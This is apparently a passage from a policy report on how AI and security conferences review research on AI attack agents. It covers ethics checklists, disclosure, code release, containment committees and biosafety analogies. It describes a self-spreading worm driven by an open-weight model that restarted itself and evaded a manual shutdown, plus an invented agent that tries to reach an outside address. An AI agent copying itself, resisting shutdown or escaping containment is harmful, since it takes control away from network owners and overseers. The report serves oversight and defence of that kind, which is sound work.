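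The call for ethics reviewers is open to volunteers and doesn't specify any expertise. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* listed "safety and security" as one of eight areas of risk, alongside areas such as data privacy, discrimination and environmental impact. A paper about a computer worm might therefore go to an expert on consent who knows little about networks.

Authors can't submit a revised paper while reviewers are discussing the original. They can promise to remove details, but the reviewers have to decide before seeing the redacted version. NeurIPS publishes the ordinary reviews of accepted papers, while ethics reviews stay private unless the authors choose to release them. Keeping them private protects any discussion of which details are dangerous, but later teams can't learn from it.

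### Misuse and disclosure in the NeurIPS code

Under the NeurIPS code, authors should consider foreseeable ways people could use their technology to harm, injure or kill others. The conference also refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, but that rule would not normally cover a study of a computer worm.

The paragraph headed "Security" covers applications that might create security vulnerabilities or cause accidents once people use them, such as an assistant that leaks a company's files. It is less relevant to a worm than the heading suggests, because a worm mostly exploits existing vulnerabilities.

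Another passage is too broad. NeurIPS prohibits circulating research that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Breaking into other people's computers is illegal in most countries, so taken literally, this would exclude much attack research, including work that NeurIPS has published. NeurIPS reviewers evidently don't read it that way, but authors can't tell where the real limit is.

Authors who expose a vulnerability should "follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". This works for a prompt injection flaw in a commercial assistant whose maker accepts reports. But it lets the owner set the timetable. Security researchers set their own deadlines because some vendors used private disclosure to delay publication indefinitely. The rule also doesn't help with papers that demonstrate a capability, because a capability has no owner to notify.

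### The checklist and the release of code

Every NeurIPS paper must include the checklist from the paper template, and the conference rejects papers without it before review (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors answer each question with yes, no or "N/A" and justify each answer in a sentence or two, and the conference publishes the answers with the paper. A "no" is not usually a reason for rejection, and NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations and possible harm.

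NeurIPS asks authors to consider whether their work could harm society. Its guidance says they should point out any "direct path" to a harmful use, and suggests remedies such as restricting access to a model or publishing defences along with attacks. A paper on a general method for training neural networks need not mention that the method could help someone make deepfakes faster. This exemption is reasonable for most technical work, but a team that improved an agent's memory could use the same reasoning to avoid mentioning hacking, even if the improvement made a small model much better at it.

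Another question is about safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse. The Toronto group could truthfully have answered "N/A", because it didn't train a model and the dangerous part of its work was the harness.

The reproducibility questions encourage authors to publish more. NeurIPS doesn't require them to release code, and reviewers can't reject a paper just because the code is missing, unless the code is central to the contribution. But every paper must give other researchers "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", and a paper about a new algorithm should make clear how to reproduce it. Of the contributions NeurIPS lists, an algorithm is probably the closest to a harness, but the Toronto group left most of the details of how its harness works out of the paper.

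The guidance on closed models offers a way around this. It allows developers to limit access to a model, for instance to registered users, if other researchers have some way to reproduce or verify the results. Vetted access to a worm's code would fit that wording, as would a test that the authors run while a reviewer watches.

NeurIPS also warns reviewers that submitted code may be unsafe to run, and recommends using a container (an isolated environment on an ordinary computer), a virtual machine or a cloud machine cut off from the network. These precautions are sensible for carelessly written code but less reassuring for a program built to take over machines, which is why the Toronto group kept its own barriers out of the worm's reach.

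### ICML, ICLR and the ACL conferences

ICML (2024) based its paper guidelines on an earlier NeurIPS checklist and asked authors whether they had discussed harms such as disinformation and loss of privacy. Since that year it has also required an impact statement in each paper, and it supplies a stock sentence for authors who see no consequence worth highlighting. This saves theorists from having to make up a risk, but researchers submitting an attack tool can use the same sentence.

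ICLR has a code of ethics and encourages authors to add an optional ethics statement, which can cover potentially harmful findings and methods. For attack research, it matters more that ICLR posts anonymized submissions online during review. If an ethics reviewer asked for part of a worm's design to be removed, attackers would already have had weeks to read it. Authors therefore have to redact such details before submitting.

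At the ACL conferences, authors fill in a checklist on the submission form. ACL Rolling Review took much of it from the 2021 NeurIPS checklist, including the suggestions about restricting access and publishing defences with attacks. A separate ethics section is optional. Reviewers have sometimes flagged papers for ethics review unnecessarily, and Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) tried to reduce this in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*.

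Once someone has flagged a paper, the ethics reviewers look for a "substantial ethical issue". ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* defines this as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of research on language. This definition works only if the norms are good. If most attack papers omit any discussion of disclosure, another paper that omits it is within the norms.

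ACL Rolling Review warns that using a language model doesn't automatically bring a paper within its scope, and mentions agents in particular. Its editors could therefore reject a demonstration of offensive capability, such as a worm, for having too little to do with language, without anyone considering whether it was dangerous.

### How often ethics changes a decision

AI conferences have published few figures on how they handle research that could help attackers. NeurIPS reported that in 2020 it rejected four papers on ethical grounds and accepted seven others on condition that their authors dealt with the concerns. It accepted about 1,900 papers that year, so ethics review affected the outcome for very few. These totals cover every kind of ethical concern, so readers can't tell from them how NeurIPS treated attack research.

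The 2026 call for ethics reviewers gives no numbers and describes rejections only as rare. In *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, a report for the Computing Research Association, Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024) thought conferences should disclose how many ethics reviews they carry out and the general outcomes. Security conferences don't routinely disclose this either, so outsiders can't compare how strict the two fields are.

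### Attack research that AI conferences have published

The machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML have all published work on AI hacking. Much of it consists of benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring what a model can do. Examples include the NYU CTF benchmark (NeurIPS 2024), Cybench (ICLR 2025) and CVE-Bench (ICML 2025). The first two use capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking puzzles that students and professionals solve for practice.

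*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, a paper at ICLR 2026, went much further. Justin Lin and colleagues, from Stanford University and elsewhere, tested agents on a large university's live network of about 8,000 computers. Ten professionals, six existing agents, and ARTEMIS, a new harness that the team had built, looked for vulnerabilities.

ARTEMIS came second and did better than nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were correct. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 for a professional. However, ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the professionals did and had trouble with graphical interfaces.

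The university had agreed to the tests, and its IT staff let through suspicious activity that they would normally have stopped. This made the experiment safer but also easier for the attackers, so the result doesn't show how ARTEMIS would perform against defenders who were trying to keep it out. ARTEMIS found ordinary flaws in the university's own systems, and the usual disclosure rules work well for flaws of this kind.

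Lin and colleagues released ARTEMIS as open-source software so that more defenders could use it, whereas the Toronto group kept its harness private. The difference is partly justified, because a network owner can run ARTEMIS to find and fix flaws, and ARTEMIS doesn't copy itself from machine to machine. However, an intruder could run it too. The ARTEMIS paper's main finding is that a better harness greatly improves an existing model, which is why the Toronto group protected its own harness so heavily. The paper was public in December 2025, before ICLR announced its decisions.

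### How authors justify building AI attackers

*On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) examines how researchers discuss the ethics of such tools. Happe and Cito began with two early systems, PentestGPT and their own wintermute, and searched for later papers that cited either one. This gave them 16 papers describing 15 prototypes, a mix of conference papers and preprints. They read all the papers, noted the themes separately and then compared notes.

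Authors mentioned ethics for 13 of the 15 prototypes, though only one paper reported involving an ethics board. They gave these reasons for publishing:

| Reason | Share or number |
|---|---|
| Defenders need to prepare | 60% |
| The prototype is not yet good enough for real attacks | 20% |
| Similar tools or papers already exist | 2 papers |
| Attackers already use language models | 2 papers |
| Defenders or decision-makers need transparency | 2 papers |

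The second reason fits badly with papers that also advertise strong results. Happe and Cito point to Singer and colleagues' study of a system called Incalmo. In the results section, Singer and colleagues reported that language models using Incalmo fully succeeded in attacks on five of ten test networks and partly succeeded in nine. In the ethics section, they reassured readers that the system had only five exploits, which limited the harm it could do. Both statements may be true, but an attacker could add more exploits.

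About half of the papers described a sealed test environment, but only three offered advice on detecting or repairing the damage. Papers that gave defenders little practical help still commonly justified the research on the grounds that defenders need to prepare.

Ten of the 16 papers released their code, three others printed example prompts, and three released neither. Happe and Cito give the release rate as 67%, but they divide the ten papers by the 15 prototypes. The rate for all 16 papers is 63%. Happe and Cito also wrote three of the 16 papers and released everything for all three, so they were partly assessing their own practice.

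The three papers that withheld both code and prompts came from Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois. In one, they argued that security researchers commonly describe a method without releasing the details, to give others time to put defences in place. Happe and Cito disagree. They accept that researchers should report individual vulnerabilities privately, but point out that security professionals usually publish general-purpose tools, such as sqlmap, which automates one common type of attack on databases. They think an agent harness belongs with those tools because it isn't tied to any single flaw.

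Their comparison is fair for many penetration testing agents. But the same fact can support the opposite conclusion, because a harness that isn't tied to one flaw stays useful to attackers after any given flaw is patched. Sqlmap also needs someone to choose the target and interpret the results, while an agent can do much of this itself. Happe and Cito acknowledge that greater autonomy increases the risk, and would rather keep a human in control than keep the tool secret. Human control protects a company testing its own network, but a criminal who downloads the code can change it to run without a human.

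The security industry restricts some of its tools. Sellers of command-and-control software, which lets an operator direct machines after breaking into them, often vet buyers, although free alternatives exist. Happe and Cito don't place AI agents in this category. The Toronto worm is closer to command-and-control software than most of the prototypes they studied, since its copies stay on captured machines and share the information they collect.

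### Disclosure in papers on language models

The other study of practice concerns attacks on AI models rather than attacks by them. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) read 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 in the ACL's online archive. The papers cover attacks that fool a model with altered text, plant a hidden trigger in it, or recover private data from it, as well as defences. They estimate that the sample covers more than a third of such work at the main ACL conferences.

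They found that 41 of the 80 papers did not discuss ethics, 37% mentioned possible misuse, and none reported coordinated disclosure. By contrast, Sri Ramulu and colleagues found that 257 of 1,154 security papers from 2024 mentioned reporting vulnerabilities.

Some of the large gap in disclosure has an innocent explanation. Many of the papers describe attacks on models that the researchers had trained themselves, or on old public ones such as Google's BERT, where a report might not have led to a fix. Some authors may also have told a company without saying so in the paper. Language researchers discussed ethics more often, in about 49% of the papers in this sample compared with 27% of the security papers, though the security sample included a great deal of work that had nothing to do with attacks.

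Lent and colleagues describe several obstacles to disclosure that security researchers face less often. A developer may have to retrain a model to remove a flaw, at great expense. AI researchers also like to test an attack on as many models as possible, so they could have to contact dozens of developers individually.

Disclosure can still work when a company controls the model. Lent and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who found a way to extract part of a commercial language model through its public interface. They reported it to OpenAI and published only after the company had reduced the risk. ICML later gave the paper an award, so waiting to publish didn't keep it from being recognized.

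Lent and colleagues also count missing code as a failure. They classed 36% of the papers as effectively closed because they provided no code, a dead link or an empty folder. This is a reasonable complaint about attacks on an old language model, since defenders have less time than attackers to rebuild a method from a description, but it would be a poor way to judge a paper on a worm. The total doesn't separate empty folders from deliberate decisions to withhold code, so readers can distinguish them only if the paper explains why the code is missing.

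### AI and security conferences compared

NeurIPS has the most detailed rules of the AI conferences, so the table compares it with the leading security conferences. The 45-to-90-day guideline comes from IEEE S&P's 2025 rules, which Cranor and colleagues quote.

| | NeurIPS 2026 | Leading security conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Required statement | A checklist in every paper, with questions on ethics, social impact and safeguards | USENIX required an ethics discussion in every paper for 2025 and 2026, and encourages one for 2027. The others range from an entry on the submission form to an optional section |
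| Who reviews flagged papers | A separate pool of volunteer ethics reviewers | A research ethics committee, often drawn from the program committee, or track chairs |
| Disclosure rule | Follow the system owner's procedure | USENIX expects disclosure before submission. IEEE S&P suggested 45 to 90 days before publication |
| Artifact rule | Code is optional, but others need some way to reproduce or verify the result | USENIX expects authors to share artifacts or justify withholding them |
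| Power to reject | Program chairs | Program chairs |
| Experience with attack research | Recent, and largely with benchmarks and attacks on models | Long, and largely with flaws that someone can fix |

Security conferences handle disclosure better than AI conferences do. They ask authors what they reported and when, while authors can complete the NeurIPS checklist without answering either question.

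AI conferences have a better form for authors to fill in than security conferences do. Several of the security researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues wanted to copy the NeurIPS checklist, partly to avoid another wave of rejections over missing ethics sections. NeurIPS also rejects papers without a checklist, but its template already contains one, so a paper would lack it only if someone deleted it. The questions also alert authors to problems they might not have considered. A checklist can still encourage thoughtless answers, and an answer of a sentence or two is too short to justify publishing an attack, although authors can refer to a longer discussion in the paper.

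A separate pool of ethics reviewers is another advantage. Cranor and colleagues recommend this arrangement for computing conferences in general and cite NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review as examples. A separate group can include philosophers, lawyers and security specialists, and its members don't have to do a full technical review as well. USENIX has moved in the same direction by adding philosophers to its committee.

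NeurIPS also makes ethics part of the ordinary score. The top two ratings on its six-point scale are for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations, so a reviewer worried about misuse can lower a paper's score without flagging it for ethics review. This gives authors a reason to address misuse properly. But that reviewer may never have seen an attack paper before, and if nobody flags the paper, no ethics reviewer will check whether the worry was justified.

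## What AI conferences could adopt and what they would have to change

AI conferences already have checklists and ethics reviewers, so they don't need to copy the security conferences' whole system. They could adopt some of the rules unchanged and rewrite others. For a few problems, neither field has a rule yet.

### Rules that would work as they stand

AI conferences could adopt the USENIX stakeholder analysis immediately, because none of its four parts depends on somebody being able to fix a flaw. A conference could require it only from authors whose AI system carries out an attack or a major part of one, to spare everyone else the work. Hantke and colleagues similarly suggest that authors use the four USENIX questions as a short checklist to certify that they don't need a longer discussion. The instructions should mention hospitals and small firms as possible victims, since the Toronto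 group's analysis had no separate entry for them.

AI conferences could also easily adopt the rule that authors must separately justify doing the research and publishing it. The NeurIPS checklist has a general question about harm to society, which a team might answer by describing how it isolated its experiments. A second question about publication would require the team to justify publishing the work as well.

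Security conferences also let ethics committee members question authors during review. This is especially useful for research on agents, because a paper may leave out actions the agent took without being told to. NeurIPS ethics reviewers already write comments that authors can answer, so the conference would only need to allow time for a second exchange.

### Rules that would need rewriting

Under the disclosure rule, security conferences ask authors whether they told the vendor. For a capability demonstration, an AI conference could instead ask who can reduce the risk, what the authors told them and when. Those parties might include the model's developer, security companies that could learn to detect the attack, and a national response team. Authors would also have to choose a publication date in advance, because there will be no patch to end the embargo.

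Cranor and colleagues already recommend that authors who consider disclosure inappropriate explain why and describe what else they are doing to reduce harm. They meant this as an exception, but it would be the norm for capability demonstrations.

In artifact review, evaluators currently download the authors' code. A worm should stay in its authors' sealed network, so confidential review would have to take place there, as a supervised test.

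Conferences also need criteria for redaction. USENIX accepts the risk of misuse as a reason to withhold artifacts but doesn't explain how to decide which details are dangerous. Guan and colleagues want the research community to agree on common criteria that balance reproducibility against misuse. They don't propose any, and two committees could both try to strike that balance and reach opposite decisions. Three more specific questions would help:

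- How long would a moderately skilled attacker need to replace the missing detail?
- Which of the paper's claims could readers no longer check?
- Could somebody with vetted access check those claims instead?

A two-page prompt would usually stay in the paper, because an attacker could write a similar one in an afternoon. The internal machine names that the Toronto group removed could be left out without discussion, since no claim depends on them. The hard case is a harness that took months to build. A committee should agree to remove details of how it works only if someone outside the team can still test the result.

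### Rules that neither field has

Neither AI nor security conferences review containment before an experiment starts. They also have no established way to alert the authorities about an alarming submission, and no firm rules for models that authors release with a paper.

A conference could prepare for an alarming submission by agreeing on a contact at a civilian coordinating agency in each region. Program chairs would first ask the authors to notify the agency themselves. If the authors refused and the danger seemed immediate, the chairs could notify the agency instead. The call for papers would have to announce this exception to confidentiality, so that authors accept it by submitting. Some teams would submit elsewhere as a result, which is a good reason to keep the exception narrow.

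Conferences need a rule for released models because a team might train an open-weight model to be better at hacking and then publish the new parameters. NeurIPS asks authors about safeguards for such models but doesn't require anyone to test them before release. Authors could run the original and retrained models on the same attack tasks and report both results. Releasing the retrained model adds little danger if it is no better than others that anyone can already download. If it is clearly better, access should by default be limited to vetted users, because nobody can recall the parameters once they are published.

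### Separate review of containment

Guan and colleagues recommend that experts review the containment of autonomous agents "independently of the scientific contribution". They want minimum requirements for network isolation, monitoring and a kill switch (a way to stop everything at once). They recommend this partly from experience, because they found that their worm research required new institutional processes.

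Their own experiment would have done well on two of these requirements, isolation and monitoring. Four independent layers kept the worm in, while one program continually checked the containment rules and another restored any that had broken. The kill switch is more doubtful. When the group tried to shut down one run by hand, they missed a copy of the worm and it spread again. A containment reviewer might have asked for a way to stop every machine without finding the copies first.

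Conference reviewers can't do this job because they see the paper only after the experiment is over. University ethics boards may decline such cases, as Sri Ramulu and colleagues note. A university would therefore need a different committee, or access to one that several universities share.

Biology has had a comparable arrangement for decades, in which institutional biosafety committees oversee laboratory containment and separate boards protect human subjects. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, summarises the current rules and a proposed replacement. Institutions that receive NIH money for genetic engineering research must now register a committee with the agency. They must also report significant accidents within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. Under the draft, each institution would instead give a written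 assurance that it will comply, and NIH would have to approve that assurance every four years.

The draft would cover all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research", according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026). A committee for AI agents could similarly use a short form to approve an agent that solves hacking puzzles in an isolated container, and save full review for systems that copy themselves or can reach the internet.

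The reporting deadline would have to be much shorter than 30 days, and 24 hours would be more sensible. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its test network, so a similar program that escaped could spread widely before a report was due.

NIH can enforce its rules because it pays for the research. AI research has no single funder with that much influence, but conferences could require authors to show that a competent committee approved their containment beforehand. This would give universities a reason to set up such committees.

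### Review before the research begins

Some security researchers want ethics review of the whole project, as well as its containment, to happen before the work starts. Hantke and colleagues describe two versions of this idea. One is preregistration, in which researchers record their plans before they collect data, a practice already common in medicine and the social sciences. The other is a system of federated review boards, which Dirksen and colleagues proposed in 2024 to carry out these early reviews.

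Early review would be more useful for a worm than for most research, because the researchers could still leave out dangerous features. It could also protect the researchers. If a committee had approved their plan for publication, reviewers would find it harder to object a year later that the work should never have started.

But researchers can't predict everything an agent will do, as the Toronto worm's automatic restarts showed. A preregistered plan would therefore need stopping conditions, such as the agent trying to disable a safeguard. It would also need a quick way to approve changes, so that researchers who find a problem don't have to choose between breaking the plan and waiting weeks for permission to fix it.

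A public register of planned attack tools would also help attackers. The board could keep the plans private and publish only a hash of each, which would later prove what the authors had promised and when.

The practical difficulty with early review is finding reviewers. The security conferences' earlier advice service was voluntary and few authors used it, but requiring review only for capability demonstrations would bring in the right projects without overloading the board, as long as their authors recognised what they were building. A team that improves an agent's memory and discovers only later that the agent has become good at hacking would miss the early review, so it should be able to apply as soon as it finds out.

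### Dual-use review in biology

Guan and colleagues also suggest learning from biosecurity. On 20 July, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced a 2024 policy on dual-use research. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or evade detection, and that could seriously harm society.

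Research that might meet that definition goes through these steps:

1. Before applying for money, the lead researcher and a review committee at the institution weigh the risks and benefits. The committee has at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest.
2. If a federal agency is considering the proposal, they write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk.
3. A single federal review body advises the agency, within 90 days if practicable.
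4. Once the work is under way, the institution's committee checks it at least once a year.
5. If the research may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead researcher stops immediately and reports it within 24 hours.

Violations can cost a researcher or an institution federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The policy works through conditions on federal funding and is not a statute. It only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures, and it acknowledges that covering all American research would take further legislation. It covers little purely computational research, so it would not apply to research on a computer worm.

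The system is also too new to have a track record. NIH's 28 July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), kept already flagged projects on hold until NIH set its own requirements. The policy's deadlines were 18 October for creating the federal review body and 17 November for guidance to institutions, although another passage gives agencies 180 days for their guidance. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees.

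AI conferences could borrow the biology policy's approach of defining risky research by its outcomes instead of its techniques. For AI agents, these outcomes might include copying themselves to new machines, hiding from security software and restarting after someone shuts them down. The biology policy covers outcomes that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood" and excludes those that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Without a similar threshold, research on almost any programming agent might need review.

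The other idea is to check some researchers' statements that their work is harmless. The federal body may audit up to 25% of these statements each year. A conference could check a much smaller random sample of authors who answer "no" when asked whether their system can carry out attacks.

The ban itself would be a poor template for AI conferences. In the biology policy, a risk mitigation plan is explicitly for preventing the dangerous research, not for doing it safely. An equivalent rule for computers would probably have stopped the Toronto experiment, because the worm was built to spread. Network owners would then have had less evidence that small open-weight models can drive a worm.

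Biologists have raised a similar objection. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology saying that the policy "broadly defines" categories of research whose loss would hamper the response to future outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the vague wording would make the rules less clear. AI conferences should expect the same complaint if they tell authors to redact "dangerous details" without explaining what makes a detail dangerous.

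In biology, the main decision also comes earlier. The funder makes it before the experiment, and journals receive only advice, for example to consider stricter review of risky manuscripts. In computing, the conference makes the main decision after the experiment. Better conference review would therefore not replace a decision before the experiment, which only universities, funders and companies can make.

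### One committee for several conferences

Authors can take a paper to another conference if they don't like the changes an ethics committee requests. Hantke and colleagues asked their 20 interviewees about merging the ethics committees of the four main security conferences, and the idea averaged 4.00 on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding outside ethics experts to the committees scored higher, averaging 4.60.

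These scores are encouraging but don't show that either reform would work. The sample was small, and the researchers had told interviewees to ignore feasibility, the main problem with a joint committee. Several interviewees brought it up anyway. The conferences have different managers and tight timetables, and nobody knew who would fund such a committee or be accountable for it.

The interviewees suggested a compromise in which a joint body would write the general rules and each conference would handle its own cases. For capability demonstrations, AI and security conferences could go further and share a pool of specialists, since there are few such papers and every conference would otherwise send requests to the same people. Each conference should still make its own decision, because if a single committee wrongly rejected a paper, the authors would have nowhere else to submit it.

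The interviewees mostly thought of outside experts as philosophers, sociologists and lawyers. A committee that reviews AI attacks would also need people who run networks or respond to break-ins, since they know which published details would help them in that work. Some interviewees worried that outsiders would lack technical knowledge or use unfamiliar terms. A network operator could work with an AI researcher, as philosophers on the USENIX committee already work with technical members.

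### An invented submission

The following invented example shows how these rules could work together. Four university researchers want to build an agent that breaks into office networks. They plan to train an open-weight model further on records of successful attacks and put it in a new harness.

| Stage | What the authors supply | Who decides | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | Containment plan, stakeholder analysis and conditions for stopping | A containment committee at the university or shared with others | They have no approval to show the conference, which can reject the paper for that reason |
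| During the experiment | Logs, and a report of any escape or attempted escape within 24 hours | The same committee | The committee withdraws its approval |
| Before submission | A record of whom they told about the risk and any new vulnerabilities | Program chairs check that it is complete | They get a week to supply it, then the chairs reject the paper |
| Ethics review | The full paper in confidence, a proposed public version and reasons for each cut | Two ethics reviewers advise the chairs | The chairs reject the paper |
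| Test of the result | A supervised run on machines the reviewers prepared | An evaluator reports to the chairs | The chairs reject the paper unless the authors offer another way to check it |
| Acceptance | Final text and a plan for the code and model | Program chairs | The chairs withdraw the conditional acceptance |
| After publication | Notice of any leak or change of plan | The publisher, under its retraction policy | The publisher can retract the paper, but can't recall any files |

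The researchers first propose running the experiment on rented cloud machines. The containment committee objects that a mistake in the settings could expose other customers, and asks the researchers to use the university's own servers with no outside connection. It also wants one switch that cuts power to all the servers. The changes take three weeks.

The agent takes over an average of 24 of the 40 machines in its test network, compared with 18 when the same harness runs the original model. In one run it tries to contact an address outside the network, and the barrier blocks it. The researchers report the attempt the same day, and the committee reads the logs and lets them continue.

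The agent also finds a previously unknown flaw in a commercial printer. The researchers report it to the manufacturer, which releases a patch before the conference. They share the results and a description of how the agent behaves on a network, but not its code, with the model's developer, a national response team and two security companies.

The main disagreement during ethics review is about the harness. One new component raises the average from 11 machines to 24, and the authors consider it their main contribution. The ethics reviewers think a moderately skilled attacker would need months to work it out. They ask the authors to report the improvement without describing the component, and to let an outside group repeat the comparison under supervision.

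Asking authors to leave a new method out of the public version would cause more trouble at an AI conference than at a security conference, because AI reviewers usually reward new methods. The conference would have to judge the full version in confidence and accept that readers will see less. ICLR, which posts submissions online during review, would have to keep such papers private. If the authors still refused to make the cuts, the chairs would reject the paper, even if every reviewer admired it.

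The conference also has to decide how the retrained model may be shared. The model is better at these attacks than any public model of similar size, so the conference allows its parameters to be shared only with vetted users. A trusted archive holds the files because the student who trained the model will graduate next year.

Authors could agree to all this and then post everything online a month after the conference. The publisher could then retract the paper, and the chairs could refuse the authors' next submission, but neither step would protect the networks. Cranor and colleagues recommend that every conference have a clear procedure for investigations and retractions, but such a procedure can only discourage authors from releasing attack code.

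### How much work this would be

Suppose a conference receives 20,000 submissions and reviewers flag 0.5% of them for this kind of ethics review. That makes 100 papers. With two ethics reviewers per paper and three hours per review, the total is:

100 × 2 × 3 = 600 hours

If each ethics reviewer takes five papers, the most that NeurIPS asked of its volunteers in 2026, the conference needs 40 reviewers for 15 hours each. Those 600 hours are a third of 1% of the 180,000 it would take to give every submission three ordinary reviews of three hours each.

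The estimate depends mostly on the share of papers that reviewers flag. At 2%, the conference would need 2,400 hours and 160 ethics reviewers. Supervised tests would add another 200 hours if ten papers needed one and each test took 20 hours. One of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees suggested that ethics committees also check a random sample of papers nobody had flagged. Checking 1% of the other 19,900 for 15 minutes each would take about 50 hours.

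The total hours are manageable, but 40 people who understand both AI agents and network security may be hard to find, especially if several conferences need them in the same month. These figures also exclude the work of the containment committees, which would fall on universities.

Cranor and colleagues warn that an ethics flag can delay a paper and put its authors at a disadvantage, and they say conferences should consider the motives of whoever raised it. A rival could flag a paper to slow it down. Requiring a written reason for each flag and running the ethics review alongside the technical review would help.

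### Objections to reform

Preprints are probably the biggest practical problem. If authors post the full method before submitting, the ethics committee can only comment on details that attackers can already read. A conference could apply its rules to authors' conduct from the start of the project. Authors who posted dangerous details without review would then risk rejection, and most academics want the publication enough to care. The Toronto group redacted its paper before posting it, so authors can do this without a conference's help. But the risk of rejection wouldn't deter authors who don't need the publication, or who post first and learn about the rules later. Cranor and colleagues call preprint archives a "work in progress" for responsible research. To close this gap, the archives would have to screen papers themselves.

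Company laboratories can ignore conferences and publish on their own websites. Conferences still have some influence, because many company researchers want to present at them, and a good public standard gives employees, customers and governments something to hold a company to. A company could also use the same containment requirements internally. But conferences can only persuade a company not to publish dangerous details, and nothing short of legislation would adequately address this.

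The objection that strict rules produce boilerplate is easier to answer. The researchers who copied ethics text or had a language model write it were responding to a rule that applied to every paper. The rules in the invented example would apply to about one paper in 200 and would require logs, dates and reasons for particular cuts. Authors could still fake these, but they couldn't copy them from someone else's paper. The single question that everyone has to answer would get some careless replies, so the conference would need the random checks.

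Critics could also say that too few reviewers have the necessary skills. Sharing specialists between conferences and training new ones would help. Hantke and colleagues proposed that experienced ethics committee members each mentor a junior colleague for a year, which their interviewees rated 4.25 on average. But one interviewee described the existing struggle to recruit reviewers as "a mess", and mentoring takes time from the people who have the least of it. These measures are good enough for reading papers but not yet for reviewing containment, which requires people who have run such experiments themselves. Very few people have, and they often compete with the authors they would review.

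Finally, restrictions may favour well-connected groups. The Toronto researchers could consult several university offices and brief government bodies. A student at a small university, or an independent researcher, might have nobody to ask. Conferences could reduce this advantage by publishing model containment plans, giving every author the same contact at a coordinating agency and accepting approval from a shared committee. The Toronto group has also promised to release its test network and document its containment practices, which will help other teams because they won't have to design their own from scratch.

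That reply is only partly adequate. Free templates don't cover the cost of isolated servers, and the people who run vetted access will probably still trust applicants from famous institutions more. Nationality is a harder problem. The biology policy excludes work that involves countries or organisations the US government considers a concern, and a conference that relied on American agencies for advice could come under pressure to do the same. The conference could refuse to consider nationality in its own reviews, but it can't exempt authors from export controls or sanctions.
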